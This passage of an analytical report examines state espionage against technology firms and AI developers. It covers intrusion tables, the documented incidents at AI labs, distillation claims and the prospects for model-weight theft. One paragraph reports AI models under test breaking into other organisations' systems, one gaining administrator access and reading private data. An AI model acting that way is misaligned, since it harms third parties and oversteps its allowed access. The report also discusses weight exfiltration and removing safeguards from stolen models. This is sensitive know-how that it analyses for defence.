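| 2022 | Viasat | Russia; US, UK and EU | Disruption | Nothing known | No |
| 2023 | 3CX | North Korea; Mandiant | Cryptocurrency companies | An employee's password | Unknown |
| 2023 | JumpCloud | North Korea; security firms | Cryptocurrency companies | Nothing confirmed | No |
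| 2023 | Microsoft | China; US review board | Officials' mail | Signing key, customers' email | No |
| 2023 | NXP | China; CyCraft and the press | Chip designs | Chip designs, email | At least in part |
| 2024 | Microsoft | Russia; Microsoft | What it knew about the group | Email containing passwords | Unknown |
| 2024 | Cloudflare | None named | Lasting access to its network | Probably 76 code repositories | In part |
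| 2024 | TeamViewer | Russia; TeamViewer, by group name | Unknown | Employee directory | No |
| 2024 | US phone companies | China; FBI and CISA | Officials' communications | Call records, some calls and texts | No |
| 2025 | Safe (Bybit theft) | North Korea; FBI | Cryptocurrency | About $1.5 billion, from Bybit | No |
| 2025 | Nobitex | Israel; outside researchers and the press | Damage | Reportedly its full code; about $90 million | Yes |
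| 2025 | F5 | China; the press, from unnamed sources | Probably access to customers | Part of its code, notes on flaws | In part |
| 2026 | ConnectWise | China; Microsoft | Policy, trade and legal bodies | Application credentials | No |
| 2026 | Binance | North Korea; FBI | Cryptocurrency | About $6.36 billion | No |

A few of these labels could reasonably be different. The tools taken from FireEye were for testing customers' defences, so they would have helped a rival offer the same service but not copy FireEye's detection products. NXP lost chip designs but said nobody could easily reproduce its chips from them. Nobitex's label is based on the intruders' description of what they published, and no state has admitted involvement.

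### Three ways to count

Under the narrowest definition, a theft counts only if it would let a rival build the product. Only the Nobitex theft qualifies, so the share is 1 in 34, or 3 per cent. However, the intruders could also have taken a complete product in any of the nine "unknown" cases or the five marked "at least in part". If they did so in all 14, which is very unlikely, the share would be 44 per cent.

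Under the second definition, which covers any substantial source code or designs, intruders took core intellectual property in 12 of the 34 cases, or 35 per cent. Counting the nine unknown cases as thefts raises the share to 62 per cent. Excluding them gives 12 of 25, or 48 per cent, but this assumes that they resemble the other cases. In most of the unknown cases, the intruders had reached code or were looking for designs, so theft was probably more likely than in the average case. About half is therefore a reasonable guess for this set.

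The third definition adds signing keys. It counts RSA's seeds and Gemalto's SIM keys among them because thieves can use them in similar ways. This adds three cases, for 15 in total, or 44 per cent. The DigiNotar and ASUS cases become unknown, because the intruders used the companies' keys but may not have copied them. Counting all 11 unknown cases as thefts raises the share to 76 per cent, and leaving them out raises it to 65 per cent.

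For each definition, the table below shows the lowest share, which counts unknown cases as no theft, and the highest, which counts them as theft.

| Cases included | Complete product | Substantial code or designs | Code, designs or signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 3–44% | 35–62% | 44–76% |
| Without the two chip-company rows | 3–41% | 34–59% | 44–75% |
| Without the four North Korean rows | 3–47% | 40–67% | 50–83% |

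Leaving out the chip companies changes the shares little, because there are only two and only NXP has a known theft. Leaving out the four North Korean cases raises the shares more, because none of them has a known theft of code or designs.

The choice of cases matters about as much. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Kyivstar, Belgacom, Commvault, BeyondTrust, Sky Mavis and Ginco also suffered intrusions blamed on states, with no reported theft of their own code or designs. Adding all seven would lower the minimum share of cases in which intruders took substantial code or designs from 35 to 29 per cent.

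Intruders took code or designs at similar rates in the cases blamed on China (six of 15) and Russia (four of eight). But all five cases marked "at least in part" are blamed on China. In the four Russian cases, the intruders took login code, testing tools or parts of products, none of which would have let a rival build the whole product. If state intruders have copied complete products for competitors, they most likely did so in the cases blamed on China.

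### What the wider counts measure

The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify the actor and intent, 54 per cent sought commercial technology, 29 per cent military technology, and 17 per cent information on civilian agencies or politicians. These percentages describe what the spies sought, not what they took, and many of the spies were employees or recruited agents rather than hackers.

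Only 46 per cent of the cases involved hacking. CSIS does not say how many of those targeted commercial technology, and the two percentages allow for anything from none to all. So the 54 per cent doesn't measure how often hackers seek company secrets, let alone how often they obtain them.

The CSIS list also counts some operations more than once. Three entries for December 2018 seem to describe the charges against APT10, the group behind Cloud Hopper, and the Trimble hackers appear in entries for both May and November 2017. At least six cases in the table above are also in the CSIS list, so the two are not independent. CSIS says its list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

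It also leaves out espionage against other countries and more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property. It does include thefts by insiders, which a table of intrusions misses because they can happen without hacking. One entry concerns a former Broadcom employee charged with stealing chip designs, and another, employees of a chip-equipment maker. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage.

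Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on a much larger sample, with data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied the data. Of these breaches, 1,099 were in the information sector, which includes software publishers and phone companies but not chipmakers. Where the motive was known, espionage was a motive in 16 per cent of the sector's breaches and money in 84 per cent. Across all sectors, espionage was a motive in 13 per cent, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

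In the information sector, 52 per cent of breaches exposed internal data, 39 per cent personal data and 24 per cent credentials. A breach can expose several kinds at once. Verizon says "internal" mostly means emails, plans and reports, so the category may include both product roadmaps and routine emails. The figures don't separate what spies took from what criminals took, so they don't measure how often states stole code.

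Verizon's figures can also change sharply from year to year. According to TechInformed, Verizon's 2025 report found that espionage in manufacturing had risen from 3 to 20 per cent of breaches in one year. The rise could reflect more spying or a change in which breaches reached Verizon. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for its full set of breaches, but this covers only chance variation. Verizon acknowledges that some kinds of breach are more likely than others to enter its data.

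Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only the company's own investigations during 2025. High-tech companies were the most frequent victims, at 17 per cent of investigations. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 per cent of its investigations, but that figure covers every industry and includes thefts by criminals. In many of these thefts, the intruders took credentials or information about the victim's network. In several incidents, they targeted code repositories and then searched them for credentials and keys, as intruders did at Microsoft in 2020. Such a theft counts under the second definition even if the intruders had no interest in the product.

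According to CrowdStrike, groups linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector in the year to March 2026. Their share in the table of cases is 44 per cent (15 of 34), but the table covers two decades and includes operations by Western states. CrowdStrike's figure compares countries' activity and doesn't show what any of them took. The company believes the Chinese groups wanted technology and intellectual property, information for the government, and access to customers, but doesn't say how often they wanted each.

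None of these sources measures how often a state intruder who enters a technology firm takes its core intellectual property. Measuring that would require a representative sample of intrusions and a reliable account of what left each network, but even the breached companies often lack such an account.

### Which way do the biases push?

Undetected theft is probably the largest source of error, and it makes the share of core intellectual property look too low. Binance would notice the loss of billions of dollars, and customers notice when their modems stop working, but a copied design is still on the victim's server afterwards. Mandiant found that espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all its investigations, and that outsiders alerted the victim in 34 per cent of all cases. These figures include only intrusions that someone eventually found.

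If thefts of code or designs were half as likely to become public as other intrusions, the 12 known cases would represent 24, and the share would rise from 35 to 52 per cent. Under the narrowest definition, which counts only thefts of complete products, the same correction would raise the share from 3 to 6 per cent. For that share to reach 23 per cent, such thefts would have to be about a tenth as likely to become public as other intrusions. Nobody has measured how much the likelihood of becoming public actually differs.

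Disclosure laws bias the figures in the same direction. The European Union and every American state generally require companies to report serious losses of personal data. A company that loses a design often doesn't have to report it unless the loss matters enough to investors, and it may prefer not to tell its competitors. Public records therefore contain more thefts of customers' data than of company secrets. A company can also disclose a theft without giving the details. The public learned how much code intruders had taken from Mimecast only when the American regulator published it.

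Court cases probably have the opposite effect. American prosecutors can charge people with stealing trade secrets, and the charges describe why the files were valuable. Few intrusions aimed at reading officials' messages produce such a detailed public account. Lists that draw heavily on criminal cases, as CSIS's does, may therefore exaggerate the share of spies who wanted commercial technology.

Security firms' choice of what to publish may have a similar effect. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), a study of their public reports, finds that they neglect attacks on civil society organisations, which can seldom afford expensive protection. The firms follow only some threats and publish only some of what they see, so researchers get what the study calls a "truncated sample". Several intrusions into mail services targeted activists. If more cases like these are missing, theft of core intellectual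 property makes up a smaller share of state intrusions than the published cases suggest.

Investigators can more easily attribute intrusions to groups they already know, because they can match new malware and servers to old ones. A theft by an unfamiliar contractor may never be counted as a state intrusion. The uncounted thefts could be of designs or of anything else, so their effect on the share involving core intellectual property is unclear. Shared tools can also mislead investigators, and TrendAI reports that many groups now rent or share them. TrendAI also found semiconductor foundries among the victims of a China-aligned group in the first half of 2026, but did not report what the group took from them.

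Confirmation bias can add to the problem. Silobreaker's *Nation-state actors and sophisticated campaigns* warns that it may draw too much attention to a country's historical enemies. An analyst who expects Chinese hackers to steal designs may also assume that this was their aim when the evidence shows only that they entered a technology firm. But *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* found no significant correlation between news coverage and attribution to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, though it did find that news organisations add their own preferences to those of the security firms they rely on.

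Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and its allies. Only three of the 34 cases are blamed on the United States or Britain, and two are known mainly because Edward Snowden leaked intelligence agency documents. None of the three involved a confirmed theft of code or designs. If other Western operations have been similar, the published record makes theft of core intellectual property look more common worldwide than it is. However, China has accused American intruders of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute, and outsiders have no comparable leaked files for the years since Snowden's leak.

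## What is documented against AI developers since 2023?

State intruders have sent infected emails to AI developers' employees, and North Korean malware has run in the process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac programs. US prosecutors have charged two engineers, one at Google and one at OpenAI, with secretly copying or recording their employers' information. By late November 2026, no government, company or court had confirmed that a state had taken model weights or training code in any of the cases below.

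The evidence varies a good deal. A jury has convicted the Google engineer, while the OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Security firms and the developers reported the emails and the malware, and describe mostly failed attempts. The US government's broadest accusation concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers without breaking into anything.

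### Emails to developers and policy experts

In May 2024 Proofpoint reported that someone had emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender claimed to have trouble with an AI tool and wanted technical staff to answer questions. The attachment installed SugarGh0st, a program that records keystrokes and lets someone else control the computer. Proofpoint inferred, mainly from the choice of targets, that the sender probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI.

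In October 2024 OpenAI said a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of working from China, had sent its employees similar emails with the same malware. The two reports may well describe the same campaign. The group had posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails sent to work addresses, but some had gone to personal addresses, which a company's filters don't cover. The blocked emails give no evidence of what the group would have looked for inside OpenAI.

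A later campaign targeted people who advise on AI policy. Proofpoint, in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), attributes it to TA419, a group it considers aligned with China. In July 2026 the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited experts to join an invented AI policy committee or contribute to an invented Senate report. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) adds that in February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

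The first email contained no link. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login window. The window passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the login and its two-step check worked, and the intruders could keep the resulting login cookie. Help Net Security does not say whether anyone was deceived.

Proofpoint inferred that the campaign was meant to help China track American AI policy and regulation. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* quotes a Proofpoint analyst as saying that this extended the group's existing interest in defence and foreign policy. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, describes AI companies as targets, but the people he lists worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, and the hackers used Anthropic's name only as part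 of their disguise. Proofpoint's inference is reasonable, because a think-tank analyst may know a lot about export controls but is unlikely to have access to model weights.

### The malware in OpenAI's signing process

On 31 March 2026, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the tampered versions of axios. Google attributed the tampering to a North Korean group. OpenAI said in April that the process had access to the certificate and key used to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding tool Codex.

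OpenAI concluded that the certificate was "likely not successfully exfiltrated", based on when the malware ran and when the process loaded the certificate. This timing is stronger evidence than a lack of suspicious traffic, because malware can't steal a certificate that hasn't been loaded yet, but outsiders would need the logs to check the timing. OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen, replaced it and told users to update their programs.

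The incident is poor evidence that North Korea wanted anything from an AI developer, because the intruders offered the tampered component to everyone who used axios.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied text from internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run models. During this period he was also working for two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

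Prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in February 2025. In his application to a Chinese talent programme, quoted by the US Department of Justice, he promised to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

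The Ding case provides the strongest evidence of theft from an AI developer, because a jury heard it and the defence could challenge it. The material counts as core intellectual property because it included chip designs. But Ding did not need to break in, so his case doesn't show what a hacker could have reached.

The verdict also doesn't prove that the Chinese government sent him, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His application to the talent programme is good evidence of that intent or knowledge. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, nonetheless says he stole the files "on behalf of China", and Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, from The Wall Street Journal, says he gave them to China.

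### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days later, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

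Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on a former OpenAI engineer's own computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that he had sorted the files by date, named them by content, and apparently uploaded some to the file-sharing service Dropbox. He had also photographed a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

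Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, says the engineer made more than 160 hours of recordings with the device in the conference room. OpenAI believes he installed that device on about 28 September, two days before staff found it, so most of the recordings must come from an earlier occasion or another device. CBS News reports that his phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder.

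Prosecutors say many of the recordings concern what "may be trade secrets". His searches inside the company suggest a narrower interest. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. NDTV reports that he also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If this is right, he was looking for the company's negotiating position, as the Chinese officers allegedly did in Westinghouse's email.

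It is unclear whom he was collecting it for. He was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and a member of the royal family who urged him to join a new AI venture in the kingdom. CBS News reports that he agreed to go once his OpenAI shares were his to keep. A government could have asked him for the recordings, or he could have made them to improve his prospects in the new job. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer.

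Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment accuses the Saudi man of intercepting conversations, not of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage. The judge had doubts about keeping him in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he was out on bond by 25 November.

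In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. Prosecutors said he took hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass on private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics. This precedent makes the suspicion about OpenAI more plausible, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

### Claims about other spies

AI developers clearly expect more cases. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November on their preparations. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter. These measures show that the companies are worried, but they could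 have taken them without having caught anyone.

Anthropic made a more specific claim in its 2026 IPO filing. It said that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it and that it expected this to continue. Such filings often list dangers that may never occur, but Anthropic described this one as having already happened. It did not say how many people were involved, which countries they came from or whether it had hired any of them. Some may have been North Korean programmers seeking a salary. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also lists the risk that outsiders could pressure employees to share secrets.

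Mint opens with a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground. The article also quotes Randy Watt, whose consulting firm sells security assessments, as saying that catching one spy means there are "half a dozen out there". He gives no evidence for the figure. Several officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Ding's case shows that this can happen but not how often, and a person's nationality is not evidence of spying.

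Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get information about its technology fairly easily. One reason was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the model weights, elsewhere under stricter controls. None of the five is reported to have said that a foreign government had obtained such information.

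### What distillation gives a rival

Distillation starts with ordinary use of another developer's model. A company sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the model's written reasoning, the new model can learn to imitate that too. The original weights and training code stay on the developer's servers.

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about rivals who distil a developer's models against its terms of use. American developers generally don't offer their services in China, so Chinese companies may use false accounts or go through resellers that hide where the requests come from.

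In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. It also alleges that they shared paid subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

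In February 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and named three of the same six companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Drew on 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi-K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi-K2 |
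| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models |
| StepFun | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and details of the requests. It also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests an attempt to copy the newest abilities, since few ordinary customers would need to switch so fast. But Anthropic published only totals, not the underlying records, and it competes with these companies.

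OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a US House committee on China. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions through outside services that disguised where the requests came from.

### How good is the proof?

The evidence that distillation has occurred is fairly strong, since two developers and three government agencies say they have seen it, but the evidence for some of the specific claims is much weaker.

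The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, the last two after the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but they don't say so. Their account of DeepSeek also doesn't explain how they connected the requests to the company.

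The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. People have mistaken it for the whole cost of the model, but that misreading is separate from the agencies' objection.

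The broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement. Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges can't establish that for DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. However, a model learns how to reason and answer questions in a later stage of training, which needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 at one such stage for R1. Another 150,000 good answers could noticeably improve the results of that stage, although DeepSeek would still have to build everything else itself. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected, and only those with Claude.

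DeepSeek has denied one version of the accusation. During peer review of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained AI-written text. Their answer came a year before the advisory and covers only R1, not DeepSeek's later models.

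The advisory says that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies don't explain this judgement in their summary, and a government can know what its companies are doing without having directed it. Even if every allegation is true, the advisory describes companies misusing a service, not a state intruder copying weights.

### Breaches with no known state behind them

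In early 2023 someone got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. NDTV reports that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only message channels open to the whole company. This may be the closest any outsider is known to have come to OpenAI's training methods, depending on what employees had written in the forum.

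The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays that report, says the company told its employees and board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI, because the forum contained no customer data. OpenAI may be right that no state was involved, but that judgement seems to rest on its own investigation.

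The breach also added to an argument inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he worried that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. He gave it to some board members after the breach. The title is a warning about weak security, not a report that China had already got in.

Security companies have got further into AI developers' systems than the 2023 intruder is known to have. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. They told OpenAI, which thanked them. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached message channels where employees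 discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. A state intruder could perhaps have used the same weaknesses first, but neither company is reported to have found such an intruder.

In other incidents of 2026, the intruder was an AI model that its own developer was testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and data, during an evaluation. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. One of them gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. These break-ins were real, but no government ordered them, so they do not count as state intrusions.

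## What does the record imply for model weights and training methods?

Past intrusions give good reason to expect that state intruders at AI developers will look for keys, email and ways into customers' systems. They are a poorer guide to whether intruders would steal model weights, because few earlier technology firms had a secret product that a thief could run immediately. They are even less useful for predicting the theft of training methods, which employees can memorize and take elsewhere.

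### Past targets and their counterparts

Most of what intruders wanted from earlier firms has a close counterpart at an AI developer.

| Past target | Counterpart at an AI developer | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training code and research notes | Copy training methods, or look for passwords and flaws |
| Signing keys and login systems | Keys for releasing apps; the identity system | Send malware to users, or log in as staff or customers |
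| Staff email | Plans, negotiations and dealings with governments | Learn what the company will release, concede or report |
| Surveillance records | Users' conversations; investigations of misuse | Read what chosen people asked; learn whom the company suspects |
| Access to customers | AI agents that work in customers' systems | Enter customers' email, files or code |

People ask chatbots about their work, health and legal problems, so a foreign intelligence service could learn more from an official's conversations than from call records. AI developers also look for state hacking groups among their users when they investigate misuse, and a group that read the findings could learn which of its accounts to abandon. Midnight Blizzard searched Microsoft's email for information about itself, probably for a similar reason.

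An AI agent that handles a company's email or code needs standing permission to open them, as Commvault's backup application does. An intruder who stole the agent's credentials would get the same permission.

The weights have no row in the table because earlier firms had nothing quite like them.

### Why a state might steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the usual starting point. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report. It calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of the developer's combined spending on data, computing and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

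A thief would avoid those costs and would not need the people who trained the model. They would need only computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, which they might be able to work out from the weights.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

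A stolen copy would also let a state do things that a paying customer can't. A developer can see what customers ask its model and can block them, but it would have no such record of a hacking group running its own copy. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or test ways around its safeguards in private before trying them on the version other people use. Intruders have probably wanted source code for much the same reason, to find flaws in a product that customers rely on.

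Since 2024 the argument has moved towards models that developers keep for themselves. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard written with staff from several AI developers, expect the best models to become more valuable for AI research inside the company than for serving customers. A state that stole such a model might speed up its own research, and one that couldn't use it might still want to keep a rival from having it. The draft is meant to stop an extremely capable attacker, so it assumes one, and it offers no evidence that any state has tried to steal such a model. But if its forecast is right, weights will become more attractive to steal, because outsiders can't download or distil a model that its developer never releases.

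### Why it might not bother

Weights lose much of their value within months. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state that can wait four months can therefore often download a model as good as the one it would have stolen.

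Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, lagged by four to seven months in these skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

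*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. But it warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside services that can make the models perform worse.

A thief would therefore gain a lead of perhaps four to eight months. The lead seems longer than average in hacking, which an intelligence service may care about most, but open models are already useful for hacking too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 per exploit, before users had received the fixes.

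The advantage could last longer if the intruders stayed. In the Brickstorm campaign, intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. If they stayed about that long at an AI developer, they might be able to copy several generations of models.

Running a large model also takes advanced chips, which are scarce in China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The shortage would be a serious problem for a company selling a stolen model to millions of customers. It would matter much less to an intelligence service, because a copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on one or two servers with eight high-end chips each. A company that sold access would also risk discovery, since the developer could compare the stolen model's answers with those of its own.

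Distillation is cheaper than an intrusion and needs no hackers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies that distil American models at large scale develop their own much faster and spend less on training. But their models are still months behind, so distillation probably doesn't give them everything. The agencies also advise American developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If that works, rivals will learn less from each answer and have more reason to steal the weights.

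### How long would the weights take to copy?

RAND expected the size of leading models to help defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, could transfer it in about 22 hours. At the average pace of APT1's largest recorded theft, 6.5 terabytes in ten months, the transfer would take about 47 days.

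So size alone would not prevent the theft, and 47 days is short compared with how long intruders often stay. But the calculation doesn't show that an AI developer would fail to notice. APT1's victim may not have measured its outgoing traffic. The ten-month average also doesn't show whether the data left steadily or in a few large bursts, which would have been easier to spot.

A developer that keeps its weights on a few machines can watch those machines closely. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines over the network, with encrypted drives for larger transfers. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte would take almost three years, and the model would be long out of date by then. The network limit would not stop an employee who could walk out with a drive.

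According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), defenders have the advantage of knowing roughly what should leave the servers, because a language model mostly produces text. But users expect to send enormous numbers of requests, which gives a thief a lot of normal traffic to hide in. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compressing the weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days, though they tested compression on models much smaller than the leading ones.

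### Training methods

Training methods take up so little data that their size gives defenders almost no help. In the main study of these methods, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a complete training system may take only tens of thousands of lines of code. Fifty thousand lines come to roughly two megabytes, which the same connection could carry in under a second. Other methods fit into a few sentences. Experts at the team's workshop said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design most leading models use, could leak in a conversation at a party.

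A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 32 months of progress, or four halvings, would make up for a sixteenfold shortage of computing power.

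This comparison is rough because the factor of 16 covers whole countries and Chinese developers already know the published methods. No American developer is known to be 32 months ahead, so stolen methods could offset only part of the shortage. Still, a country short of chips has a particular reason to want efficient training methods, since the shortage makes them more valuable while making stolen weights harder to use on a large scale.

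Some methods stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, depending on how soon someone else discovers or improves on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained it before publication could have used it to improve each new model.

To use a stolen training method, a thief also needs computers, data and good engineers. Chinese developers have all of these, though less computing power than American developers. But such engineers also develop their own methods, which weakens the motive to steal. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones despite using much less computing, partly because of the company's own innovations.

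A rival may be able to learn a training method by hiring someone who knows it. AI developers often recruit from one another, and even an honest engineer remembers what worked at the last job. Mint reports that xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming he had taken confidential files, and that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over similar claims. OpenAI tells its employees to wipe their whiteboards and to use screen protectors on public transport.

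Training methods are harder to secure than weights because many more people need to know them. A developer can keep its weights on guarded servers, but engineers discuss methods in documents, messages and meetings. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, counts 38 ways to attack weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 for methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees. The counts don't measure how likely each attack is, but the experts at the workshop consistently worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

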